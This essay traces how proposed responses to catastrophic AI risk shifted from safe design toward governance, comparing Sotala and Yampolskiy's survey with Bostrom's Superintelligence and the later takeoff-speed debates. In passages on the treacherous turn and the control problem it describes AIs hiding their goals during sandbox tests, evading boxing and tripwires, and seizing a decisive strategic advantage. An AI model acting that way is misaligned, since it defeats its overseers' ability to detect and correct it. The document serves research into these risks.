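# The return of governance and societal safeguards as responses to AI risk since 2014

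## AI risk as it was understood around 2014

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do serious harm on a global scale, up to human extinction. Some proposed responses concern the design of AI systems, meaning what a system can do and which goals it pursues. Others are societal responses, which act on laws, institutions, incentives or public preparedness. Around 2014, the main surveys put safe design first and gave societal responses a supporting role. Since then, laws, outside inspection of AI companies, layered safeguards and AI systems that check one another have become central to research and policy.

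Two works give the clearest view of how AI risk was understood around 2014. One is *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey meant to give newcomers and veterans a map of every major proposal. Kaj Sotala worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studied how to make advanced AI safe, and Roman Yampolskiy worked at the University of Louisville. The institute first issued the survey as a technical report in 2013. In a post of the same title announcing the report, Sotala called it the first comprehensive survey of the field and said it ran to 82 pages, with over 250 references. The physics journal *Physica Scripta* published a revised version online in December 2014, in a volume dated 2015.

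The other work is *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom disputed the assumption that nobody needed to take the future risks of AI seriously yet. His book reached far more people. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, noted that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had recommended it, and that Musk had given $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. Before the book, by Brundage's account, the topic had been discussed mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and books by journalists.

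Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote their survey before Bostrom's book came out, and said in a footnote that they had no time to work it in. They drew on Bostrom's earlier papers, so the two works share many ideas, though their classifications of the possible responses differ.

### The basic concepts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. A chess program may beat every living player but be unable to draft a letter, whereas an AGI could learn both tasks, and later a job that did not exist when it was built. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported that many researchers expected AGI within twenty to one hundred years, but warned that experts had a very poor record of predicting it.

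Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, including engineering, physics and negotiation. Bostrom suggested that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. He considered other routes to such an intellect, such as genetic enhancement and computer emulations of human brains, but thought AI the most plausible. He also expected AI to eventually have enormous advantages over biological minds, including that people can copy it, edit it and give it more memory.

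Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far more powerful. In a one-year takeoff, for example, AI systems would match good human researchers at the start of the year and outclass all of humanity by the end. Sotala and Yampolskiy called a takeoff soft if people could still interact with the systems and correct them while it was happening, and hard if an AGI took effective control of the world within a few years or less. They borrowed the term "hard takeoff" from writers who had meant months or less.

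A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder, such as a government, a company or an AI, could take control of the world against all opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, adds that this depends on the situation, so a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Bostrom argued that a single AI project might get far enough ahead of its rivals to achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever those goals were.

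The treacherous turn is the point at which an AI that cooperated while weak becomes strong enough to stop cooperating. Bostrom illustrated it with a story in the book excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. Over some decades, driverless vehicles and military robots improve and their accidents become rarer, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A team then builds a general AI and tests it in a sandbox (an isolated environment). Its behaviour is excellent and improves as it becomes more intelligent. The team lets it out, and it begins to reshape the world according to its own goals.

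An AI could behave well at first and cause harm later without having planned to from the beginning. Bostrom imagined an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful, so it answers questions well and makes money. Once it is more intelligent, it realises that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. If it already has a decisive strategic advantage, nobody can stop it. If it does not, it may conceal the idea until it does. In both cases, the AI's early good behaviour was genuine but a poor predictor of its later behaviour.

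The control problem is how the makers of a superintelligence can ensure that it does what they intend. Bostrom approached it through the principal-agent problem of economics. The legal scholar John Danaher, in a chapter summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explained that problem with the example of someone too busy to look for a house who hires an agent to find one. The agent wants the fee, will never live in the house, and can lie about how many houses he or she looked at. Bostrom found two such problems in an AI project. Sponsors have to make sure that the engineers they hire serve the sponsors' interests, which is a familiar difficulty. The engineers have to make sure that the AI serves the engineers' interests, even after it has become more capable than they are. Only the second is the control problem, and Bostrom held that its solution must be in place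 before the AI becomes superintelligent.

### Two arguments for catastrophe

Sotala and Yampolskiy gave two separate arguments that AGI could cause a catastrophe, by which they meant serious damage to human well-being worldwide, with ten million or more deaths.

One argument was that people would come to rely on AGIs too much to replace them easily. Firms automate work because machines are often cheaper and faster than people and make fewer errors. An AGI that could learn most jobs without expensive re-engineering would strengthen that incentive, and as AGIs took over more of the work, they would also make more of the decisions. An AGI might gain power over a company by running it as an executive, or by carrying out the many small tasks the company needed to operate. Over time, AGIs would become harder to replace, even if they no longer served people.

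In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy relayed a worry about APACHE, an expert system that advised doctors. As the profession came to trust it, doctors might start to follow its recommendations automatically and find them hard to challenge, until the system in effect dictated clinical decisions. This would happen without anyone deciding to hand over authority and without any hidden plan in the software. Sotala and Yampolskiy also pointed out that officials often follow set procedures to avoid blame for mistakes, and that following an AGI's advice would protect them even better.

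The other argument starts from a sudden jump, in which AGIs quickly become far more numerous or far more intelligent. Sotala and Yampolskiy described three ways this could happen:

- **Hardware overhang.** Computers may become powerful enough for AGI before anyone has the software. Bostrom had estimated the capacity of the human brain at about 10¹⁷ operations per second, and the roboticist Hans Moravec at 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer of November 2012 reached 10¹⁶ on a related but not directly comparable measure. If hardware keeps running ahead, the first working AGI program could soon run in thousands or millions of copies.
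- **Speed explosion.** An AGI that thinks at human pace designs faster hardware for itself. Running on that hardware, it needs less time to design the next generation, and so on until it meets physical limits.
- **Intelligence explosion.** An AGI works out how to build a smarter AGI, which uses its greater intelligence to build one smarter still.

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the period before such a jump might look reassuring. Suppose that a share *h* of the work of developing AI still needs humans, and that machines do the rest in almost no time. Development can then be at most 1/*h* times as fast as with humans alone, which is twice as fast when *h* is one half and a hundred times as fast when *h* is 1%. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, possibly after years of gradual progress.

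Both arguments also need a reason why powerful AGIs would do harm, and the reason Sotala and Yampolskiy gave was indifference to people rather than malice. Brundage summarised the two standard supporting claims from Bostrom's book. Under the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an agent as clever as Einstein could in principle devote itself to counting blades of grass. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to seek some of the same means, such as their own survival and more resources. An AGI that did not care about people could therefore harm them while pursuing another goal. Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledged that owners might also use AGIs for weapons or political takeovers, but concentrated on harm that the owners did not intend.

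Either argument could hold without the other. The argument from reliance applies even if firms and governments adopt many ordinary systems for sensible reasons over decades, with no fast takeoff and no single AI pulling ahead of the others. The argument from a sudden jump could hold in a society that had barely begun to depend on AI, and such a jump would leave people little time to correct mistakes. The two could also combine, as in the takeoff Sotala and Yampolskiy described, which stays soft for ten years and then turns hard after a hardware breakthrough. Bostrom's central scenario, in which a single project gains a decisive strategic advantage, is much closer to the sudden jump.

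On both arguments, one safe AGI is not enough. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that people frequently forget this, and that a response must also make nearly all other AGIs safe or stop the unsafe ones from doing considerable harm. A careful team of engineers cannot meet that requirement just by making its own system safe.

### Two ways to sort the responses

Sotala and Yampolskiy divided the proposals by where they act. Societal proposals act on the world around AI. They range from doing nothing, through regulating research and fitting AGIs into existing legal and economic systems, to giving up the technology. External constraints restrict an AGI from outside, for example by confining it to an isolated computer. Internal constraints are built into the AGI's design, for example by having it learn human values and act on them.

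Bostrom's division is narrower, because it covers only solutions to the control problem. Capability control limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection shapes its goals. Danaher's summary for the IEET lists boxing, stunting and tripwires among four methods of capability control. Boxing restricts the AI's contact with the world, in the extreme case to typed answers of "yes" or "no". Stunting slows the AI down or withholds information from it. Tripwires are tests that trigger a shutdown of the project if, for example, the AI shows an unexpected new ability.

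The remaining method is to use incentives, arranging the AI's surroundings so that cooperation serves its goals. In Bostrom's most detailed version, the AI values reward tokens, which are secret strings of numbers, above everything else. The first token gives it 99% of the satisfaction it can ever have, the second gives 99% of what is left, and so on. The next token is always worth far more than all later ones combined. If misbehaving carries at least a 2% risk of losing that token, and cooperating carries a risk below 1%, the AI does best to cooperate.

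Motivation selection also has four methods, described in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (Danaher, 2014). Direct specification writes rules into the AI, like Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not let a human come to harm. Danaher's example of how this could fail is a robot that puts everyone into an artificial coma to keep them safe. Domesticity gives the AI modest aims, such as only answering questions. Indirect normativity gives it a procedure for working out what people would want after long reflection. Augmentation starts with a mind that already has decent motives, most obviously a human one, and makes it more intelligent.

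The two schemes partly overlap. External constraints resemble capability control, and internal constraints resemble motivation selection. But Sotala and Yampolskiy class enhancing human minds as a societal proposal, while Bostrom treats augmentation as a form of motivation selection. The schemes differ more over the responses that have since returned to prominence, which include AI governance (the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI), checks on developers, layered safeguards that still hold if one fails, and AI systems that monitor one another.

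| Response | In Sotala and Yampolskiy's scheme | In Bostrom's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, treaties and regulators | Societal proposals: regulation of research, legal and economic controls | No slot |
| Institutional checks on developers | Societal proposals: review boards | No slot; they bear on the separate problem between sponsors and engineers |
| Layered safeguards | No heading of their own; one version, virtual worlds nested inside each other, comes under external constraints | No slot of their own; Bostrom advises using tripwires together with other methods |
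| AI systems that check one another | External constraints: "AGI enforcement" and the comparison of several AGIs' answers | A partial slot, among the incentive methods |

Some societal proposals were already concrete, including those for review boards. Yampolskiy had suggested boards modelled on those that oversee medical and social research at universities, with powers ranging from supervising research to banning it completely. The jurist Richard Posner wanted a federal board that could forbid projects posing an undue risk to human survival. Wilson had outlined a treaty that would require states to regulate or temporarily suspend dangerous research once a body of experts found reasonable cause for concern.

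The idea of AI systems checking one another is hard to classify. Bostrom's incentive methods include placing an AI in a setting where it has to cooperate with other AIs. *Superintelligence 13* (2014), notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares such methods to the punishments and social repercussions that keep people in line. The book also has a section on institution design, but it is in a later chapter on how an AI acquires values, outside the two classes of control method. Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed mutual policing by AGIs under its own heading, but remarked that it looked more like a way to implement internal constraints than an independent proposal.

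Bostrom's scheme leaves out governance because laws act on the people who build an AI, and the scheme addresses the control problem, which begins after those people have decided what they want from it. Bostrom did turn to society in the closing chapters, where he called for AI projects to collaborate and proposed that superintelligence should serve all of humanity. Brundage found this part lucid but fairly abstract, with few concrete suggestions for how to act.

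Some of Bostrom's first readers noticed the gap. The reading group notes in *Superintelligence 13* mention the economist Robin Hanson, who held that having the right values matters less for AIs than being subject to the same institutions that keep peace among people. Sotala and Yampolskiy had classed that idea under legal and economic controls, while the reading group added it to the chapter as an outside view. A political scientist in the group objected to how often the other participants wrote "we", pointing out that politics always includes a "them" and that even within one country several security agencies would compete to build such systems, some less carefully than others.

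## Why the early surveys put safe design ahead of institutions

The early surveys saw some value in societal responses. Sotala and Yampolskiy put regulation among the five proposals they found most promising for the medium term, along with merging humans with machines, confining an AGI, limiting it to answering questions (an "oracle"), and giving it motives that make it easier to control. They did not think that any of the five would solve the problem. Regulation and enhanced human abilities might "somewhat reduce" the risk. The other three could help a cautious team build a safer AGI, but would not stop a careless team from building an unsafe one.

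For the long run, the early surveys favored AGIs that people could trust to act freely. They described value learning, in which an AGI works out what humans value and acts on it, as the most reliable route if someone could make it work.

| Proposal | Class in the survey | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Funding research into safe AGI | Societal | The primary solution |
| Regulating AGI research | Societal | Worth supporting, but possibly infeasible |
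| Integrating AGIs with society | Societal | Works only in combination with safe AGIs |
| Running human minds on computers | Societal | Might buy time, probably not sufficient |
| Giving up the technology | Societal | Not viable |
| Confinement | External constraint | Useful for AGIs of limited intelligence |
| Value learning | Internal constraint | Most reliable in the long run, if it can work |
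| Human-like designs | Internal constraint | Less reliable, possibly easier to build |

Sotala and Yampolskiy's "primary solution" had a technical goal, but it was also a societal proposal, because somebody had to organise and pay for the work. They put research funding from governments, companies and donors in the same group as review boards. McGinnis, whom they cited, wanted governments to fund work on safe AGI instead of regulating AGI.

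They supported regulation despite its practical hurdles, partly because many technologies had already come under international rules. They also thought an arms race to build AGI would be one of the worst possible scenarios. They rejected giving up AGI because they knew of no general, multi-use technology that humanity had abandoned for good.

### The argument against relying on integration

Supporters of integration expected AGIs to arrive and wanted laws and markets to be ready for them. Hanson, for example, thought it was more important for AGIs to respect law and property than to have good values. Young people could in principle band together and take old people's savings, but they let old people retire with their wealth. AGIs might likewise let humans keep theirs.

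Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that AGIs would have any reason to keep this bargain once people had little power. They borrowed an example from the economic historian Gregory Clark about Britain's working horses, which fell in number from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924. The horses could always have kept their jobs at a low enough wage, but after the internal combustion engine arrived, that wage no longer covered their feed. AGIs could also ruin people without breaking property law, by talking them into bad trades or selling them addictive products.

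Sotala and Yampolskiy also did not expect AGIs to absorb good values just by living in a good society. Societies have no reliable way to instil chosen values even in humans. They cited research suggesting that therapy does not reform psychopaths and may make them more dangerous, because they use their improved social skills to manipulate others. An AGI could also conceal its goals throughout its education.

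Their case against relying on integration comes down to four premises:

1. Integration works only in a soft takeoff. A small group of AGIs that quickly gained control of the world would leave no time for gradual adjustment.
2. Some AGIs may never adopt cooperative values, whatever their environment.
3. Society would therefore need strong enforcement against unsafe AGIs. Even a soft takeoff would eventually make AGIs too powerful for humans and narrow AI to police, so the enforcers would have to include AGIs that are already safe.
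4. The right safe design could lead to a good outcome even in a hard takeoff.

They concluded that it was "currently better" to focus on creating safe AGIs. Later writers have disputed the first three premises, disagreeing about how fast takeoff would be and whether AIs could police one another. But the argument has a gap even if all four premises are true.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The first three premises imply that integration requires safe design. The fourth is that safe design might succeed even if takeoff is too fast for integration to work. If so, research on safe design is useful at any takeoff speed, while preparing society for AGIs is useful only if takeoff is soft, which would be a good reason to begin with design.

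The gap is in premise 4. A safe design protects people only if developers use it, and by Sotala and Yampolskiy's own standard, nearly all AGIs must be safe or restrained. Suppose twenty projects build AGIs, each with an independent 95% chance of using the safe design correctly. The chance that all twenty do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Even at 99% per project, it is only about 82%. Research can improve these odds by making the design cheaper and easier to use, but laws, inspections and treaties are needed to make a developer in a hurry adopt it.

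A defender of premise 4 could reply that one safe AGI might be enough if it stopped all the others. Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed two such ideas. Holden Karnofsky had suggested that the first team to build an AI that only computes answers could use it to become powerful enough to prevent other AGIs. Ben Goertzel had proposed an "AGI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than humans, with powerful surveillance and a large force of robots. The nanny would block dangerous technologies for a fixed period and then hand over to a more intelligent successor.

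This reply is strongest in a hard takeoff, where the first AGI may gain control of the world and so may be the only one that has to be safe. But the careful team would then have to finish before teams that spend less time on precautions. Its chances would depend on who funds it and whether anyone restrains its rivals, which are again matters for institutions. Success would also leave one project in charge of the world. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that the Nanny would have to come to power ethically, and they were unsure that anyone could make it work.

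A soft takeoff may be no easier for safe designs. Sotala and Yampolskiy mentioned the argument that it could produce many competing AGIs, and that those least constrained by respect for human values might win. They also worried that AGIs modelled on the human mind would lose to designs that were easier to modify. In such a market, a developer with a safe but less competitive system would need rules that also applied to its competitors.

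Enforcement also reduces the number of developers who have to adopt the safe design. Without it, nearly all AGIs must be safe, rather than just enough of them to restrain the others. Safe design therefore needs either enforcement or near-universal adoption, and integration in turn needs some safe AGIs.

The argument therefore supports putting safe design first, but it doesn't establish that safe design is sufficient. On the whole, Sotala and Yampolskiy claimed only that it should come first. They qualified their claim with "currently", said that the best course might combine several proposals, and expected safety research to yield the constraints that would make integration possible later.

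Even the claim about priority depends on how long each kind of work takes. If integration cannot succeed without safe AGIs, that does not mean work on institutions should wait until safe AGIs exist. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported a warning that governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made it obvious to everyone that AGI was possible. Human-level AGI might follow soon after, while negotiating a new kind of arms control treaty would take much longer. If so, even someone who accepts all four premises has a reason to start work on institutions early.

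### Bostrom on the balance of power

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) treated legal and social pressure as one of his incentive methods. In his example, a billionaire sets up a charitable foundation that becomes more powerful than she is. She writes its purpose into the bylaws and appoints a sympathetic board, a form of motivation selection. If that fails, the foundation still has reasons to obey the law and treat its staff acceptably, because otherwise the authorities could fine it or shut it down. A superintelligence might behave well for similar reasons if it had to get along with others.

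Bostrom argued that social integration requires a balance of power, because legal and economic sanctions cannot restrain an agent with a decisive strategic advantage. He therefore thought it unreliable in a winner-take-all takeoff that was fast (minutes to days) or medium (months or years). A slow takeoff, over decades or centuries, would be more likely to leave several projects with similar abilities.

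Bostrom estimated how far apart AI projects might be by looking at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and satellite launches. The leading country was ahead of its nearest rival by about one to sixty months. With gaps of that size, one project could complete a fast takeoff before any other began, while a slow takeoff would involve several projects at once.

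The outcome of a medium takeoff is harder to predict, but Bostrom gave an example in which a project could win even with a rival close behind. In his example, takeoff lasts a year and the leading project starts six months before the next. A project needs nine months to reach the "crossover" point, after which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement, and another three months to become strongly superintelligent. The leader finishes in month twelve, but the second project does not reach the crossover until month fifteen. Although the two takeoffs overlap for six months, the leader still has three months in which it could disable its rival before the rival reaches the crossover.

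Bostrom thought that projects might therefore have to synchronise their progress deliberately to preserve a balance of power, unless takeoff was slow. Even if the balance prevented any one AI from taking over the world, an AI with arbitrary goals would still use its share of power to pursue them. He compared such an AI to a foundation that gets its mission from a random word generator, which wouldn't threaten the species but would waste an opportunity.

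He also considered whether AIs might acquire human-friendly goals by interacting with people, as humans internalise the norms around them. He did not think this would happen with every kind of mind. Many agents would resist changes to their final goals, because an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about.

Bostrom objected to treating social integration as the solution, but he did not discard incentives altogether. He declined to rank his control methods from best to worst, since even a fairly insecure method may be worth using if it combines easily with others.

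### Multipolar outcomes

Bostrom gave a chapter to multipolar outcomes, in which several superintelligent agents share power after the transition. He began with an economy of the kind Hanson had studied, with little regulation, strong property rights and cheap digital workers. Because anyone could copy these workers, human wages would fall below what a person needs to live. Owners of capital, who have long received about 30% of the world's income, would receive nearly all of it. Members of a funded pension scheme could become rich, while people who owned nothing would depend on charity or the state.

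Bostrom accepted that, if property rights held, total human wealth could grow even without any solution to the control problem. This is close to Hanson's position. But Bostrom gave several reasons why people might not keep their wealth. Machines might transfer it to themselves. A population of digital minds could also double within minutes, which would push average incomes towards subsistence unless property rights or population controls prevented it.

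The balance of power might not last either. If two superintelligent projects emerged a few days apart and did research thousands of times faster than humans, the leader could develop a technology in those few days that gave it a decisive strategic advantage, unless its discoveries leaked to the other project just as quickly.

A treaty could in principle prevent such races, but Bostrom described several obstacles. The parties would have to agree on how to divide the gains. They would also have to detect cheating, which might get harder when digital minds can design weapons without leaving much physical trace. If a cheat could gain so much that the others' reaction no longer mattered, the parties would need an enforcer strong enough to overrule any of them. Bostrom suggested that they could trust such an enforcer if they supervised its design together, but this would require highly effective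 motivation selection.

This is close to premise 3 of Sotala and Yampolskiy's argument. In both works, enforcement among advanced AIs has to wait until someone can build an AI with dependable motives. Bostrom was more hopeful in one respect, because he thought the enforcer's designers might be superintelligent by then.

Such an enforcer would be what Bostrom called a singleton, a world order with a single agency that can solve all major global coordination problems. A singleton could be a dominant AI or a tyranny, but also a democracy or a set of global norms with effective enforcement. So safe design and institutions were closer in Bostrom's thinking than his list of control methods suggests.

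### Races and collaboration

Institutions serve a different purpose before the transition, when the danger is that rival developers will cut corners on safety. Bostrom gave institutions more weight in this period and supported his view with a simple model of a race. Each team picks a level of safety for its AI, from 0 (completely unsafe) to 1 (perfectly safe). Precautions slow a team down, and the team with the best combination of capability and speed builds the first AI.

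For instance, suppose two equally capable teams both choose a safety level of 0.8, which gives the winner an 80% chance of a good outcome, and losing is worth nothing. Each team has a 50% chance of winning, so each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the full prize. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.79, it is certain to win and expects 0.79 of the prize. The other team then does better by going slightly lower, and this continues until both safety levels reach zero.

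This effect is weaker when teams differ more in capability, because cutting safety is then less likely to change who wins. The race is more dangerous with five teams than with two, and less dangerous if the teams have a stake in one another's success. Bostrom also reported that the expected risk rises when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities, which suggests that openness alone may not make a race safer.

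*Superintelligence 28* (2015), a later set of notes for the online reading group on the book, corrects an earlier description of the model. If precautions had only disadvantages, nobody would ever take any, with or without a race. But they also have a benefit, because a team gains nothing by winning control of a ruined world. In many versions of the model, teams therefore still invest in safety, but less than they would want to.

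Bostrom thought that collaboration would reduce haste, leave more resources for safety, lower the risk of violent conflict and help projects share ideas about the control problem. He thought it would probably also spread the benefits more widely. But he expected an international project to need a great deal of trust and extreme security, perhaps with its scientists physically isolated from the rest of the world. Such trust was lacking at the Reykjavík summit in 1986, when Ronald Reagan offered to share missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe the offer, because the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows.

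Timing was another difficulty. Countries and companies can agree most easily to share the benefits while nobody knows who will win, but at that stage few of them take superintelligence seriously enough to negotiate. Bostrom therefore proposed only a moral norm for the time being, the "common good principle" that people should develop superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. A company could act on it by adopting a windfall clause, a commitment to share any profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year with everyone. Such a promise costs almost nothing in advance, because hardly any company expects to make that much.

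Bostrom, too, ranked other work above technical research in his advice on what to do first. He looked for problems that were urgent, that seemed good to solve in a wide range of scenarios, and on which a little extra effort would make a large difference. World peace did not meet the last criterion because so many people were already working on it. The objectives that best met all three were strategic analysis, meaning a search for arguments that could overturn existing priorities, and building a base of capable supporters and donors. Technical safety research came next, in a list of more specific measures that also included promoting good practices among AI researchers.

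He also thought that private individuals could reduce the risk most in scenarios where governments and other big players paid little attention to AI. Activists might therefore concentrate on those scenarios, even if they considered government involvement more likely. This was reasonable advice for a small group in 2014, when Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects. But the advice was about where a few people could have the most influence, so it gave no reason to think that institutions mattered less than safe design. It would also apply much less once governments became interested.

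### Early objections

Brundage, who reviewed the book in 2015, thought Bostrom had contributed much more on safe design than on collaboration. Bostrom recommended that AI companies invest in one another, but did not explain how to bring this about in a competitive market. He also wanted society to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Brundage found that hard to disagree with, but the book gave little help in telling the two apart.

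Brundage also noted that some researchers doubted whether one project could race ahead of all the others. Hanson, for example, saw intelligence as many separate mental skills, with no single place to improve it. If Hanson was right, the balance of power that Bostrom considered fragile might be normal, and Bostrom's main reason for distrusting social integration would be much weaker.

In comments published in *Superintelligence 28*, Brundage looked more closely at the assumptions behind the proposals for collaboration. A highly secret international project makes less sense if advanced AI is built through a long series of small steps than if one breakthrough could be decisive. Brundage also questioned whether safety necessarily slows a developer down. Customers might prefer companies that behave responsibly, and systems that work closely with people might have to be safe to be useful. Changing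 what the field rewards could also help, since researchers may have had more to gain from papers showing new capabilities than from work on safety.

One participant in the reading group was unconvinced, arguing that most of what people can achieve is in cases where incentives point the wrong way, so it matters little that they sometimes point the right way. That is a sound rule for deciding where to direct effort, but Brundage was also asking how often incentives point the wrong way, which affects how much regulation and coordination a safe outcome would require.

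Another participant, a software developer, thought that a large international project would probably be late, over budget and full of bugs. The alternative suggested in *Superintelligence 28* was for one small team to write the software while outside teams looked for flaws. If an outside team found a bug, the prestige of writing the AI would pass to that team. The developer had read that a company writing software for the space shuttle used a similar adversarial process.

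Brundage's broadest objection was that AI already affected billions of people every day in 2015, so designing and governing it more democratically might be important whether or not anyone ever built a superintelligence. The case for institutions would no longer depend on how fast takeoff was or whether anyone had solved the control problem.

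## Takeoff speed and how much time institutions have

Brundage's broadest case for institutions holds at any takeoff speed, but the 2014 argument against relying on them depends on the speed, because its first premise is that integrating AIs into society works only in a soft takeoff. Writers have drawn the line between soft and hard takeoffs in very different places, so whether the world is heading for a soft one depends partly on the definition used.

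### What counts as fast

Sotala and Yampolskiy extended the term "hard takeoff" from the months in Bugaj and Goertzel's definition to a few years, because even that might be too little time for society to react properly. Their definition therefore depends partly on how fast institutions act, and a two-year takeoff might count as soft if parliaments and treaty conferences worked ten times faster.

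Bostrom's fast, medium and slow takeoffs differ only in how long they last, but AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, noted that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An eight-year doubling would also come before a two-year one. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over twenty years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards.

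The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how abrupt a slow takeoff could look. In its example, AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and its output triples every year. The table adds the assumption that human output starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
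| 1 | 103 | 4 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 13 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 38 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 | 53% |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 | 102% |

Total output more than doubles between years 0 and 4, and only then doubles within a single year, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. Now suppose that AGI arrives in year 2, when AI produces about a tenth of everything, and that AGIs have effective control of the world by year 5, when they produce three quarters. That takes three years, which is hard by Sotala and Yampolskiy's definition, too long to be hard by Bugaj and Goertzel's, and medium by Bostrom's (months or years). (Output is not the same as control, of course. AGIs might take over well before they made up most of the economy, or never.)

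### Speed and discontinuity

A takeoff can be fast without a discontinuity, which is a sharp break from the earlier trend. Its speed depends on how long the whole transition takes. Sotala and Yampolskiy contrasted a long series of software upgrades, each a 1% improvement, with a single upgrade from the level of a chimpanzee to roughly that of a human. The series is more gradual, but capability would still double about every three days if a 1% upgrade arrived every hour.

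Tom Davidson forecast a gradual but fast AI takeoff. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, he expected it to take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

Institutions need both warning of a problem and time to respond. If AI progress is continuous, weaker systems will probably cause smaller versions of a problem before stronger ones cause the full version, which gives institutions a warning. The speed of progress determines how long they have to act on it.

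### Will progress be gradual?

Hanson debated takeoff speed in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hanson did not expect a slow transition. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported his suggestion that AGI might make the economy double in months rather than years. He saw this mainly as another Industrial Revolution and doubted that one system would pull far ahead of everyone else. He also expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes as less likely because machine learning has since progressed much faster than brain uploading.

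Christiano revived the case for gradual progress without relying on uploads. It is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version earlier. AI slightly weaker than the most powerful kind would already be transforming economies and armies. He expected that AI able to raise world growth to 50% a year would arrive before AI able to raise it to 100%, probably by some years. By then, any project that made a further advance would have rivals nearly as strong.

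History gives this argument some support. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the records of many technologies and found some, but mostly where people switched to a different physical method, as with nuclear weapons.

Yudkowsky replied that AI differs from other technologies because it can improve the process that creates it. This process dies out if each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, and explodes if each leads to more than one. Steady growth would require each improvement to lead to almost exactly one more, which Yudkowsky thought unlikely. He also argued from evolution that a fairly small change in the brain may be enough to cross a threshold in general intelligence, since humans and chimpanzees are close relatives but only humans build rockets.

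Gradualists reply that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and improved intelligence only when that happened to help, while AI developers aim at intelligence directly and should therefore find the intermediate stages useful. They also expect an AI that makes researchers 5% faster to come before one that replaces them, so self-improvement would start in a weaker form. On this view, expecting a jump requires a separate reason to think that AIs just below some threshold would be of little use in research.

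Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed their disagreement about takeoff speed in September 2021. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, Christiano expected the world to look "pretty crazy" already by the time AGI arrived, after several years of wild economic growth. Yudkowsky thought growth would more likely stay around 5% a year until a sudden catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Tom Adamczewski traced the wider shift towards gradual scenarios, among other changes, in a study of arguments about AI risk.

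So far the evidence is mixed. As Christiano expected, AI has begun to speed up AI research well before it can do all of that research. But world output is far from doubling in four years, and a much faster takeoff may begin before it does. In the model behind the table above, the dividing line is roughly threefold annual growth in AI output. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

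If AI output grew eightfold every year, world output would start its first one-year doubling when AI produced only about a seventh of the total. World output would have grown by only about 30% over the previous four years. Takeoff would therefore be fast by Christiano's test, even though AI output had grown smoothly. Revenue is a poor stand-in for output, and companies seldom keep growing eightfold a year once they are large. Still, by this calculation, gradual progress in AI need not produce the years of visible economic upheaval that would alert governments.

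### Measuring progress with time horizons

Because economic output may react late, many forecasters use a more direct measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR records the time skilled professionals need for tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives AI agents the same tasks. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%.

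An agent running GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. A two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for two hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

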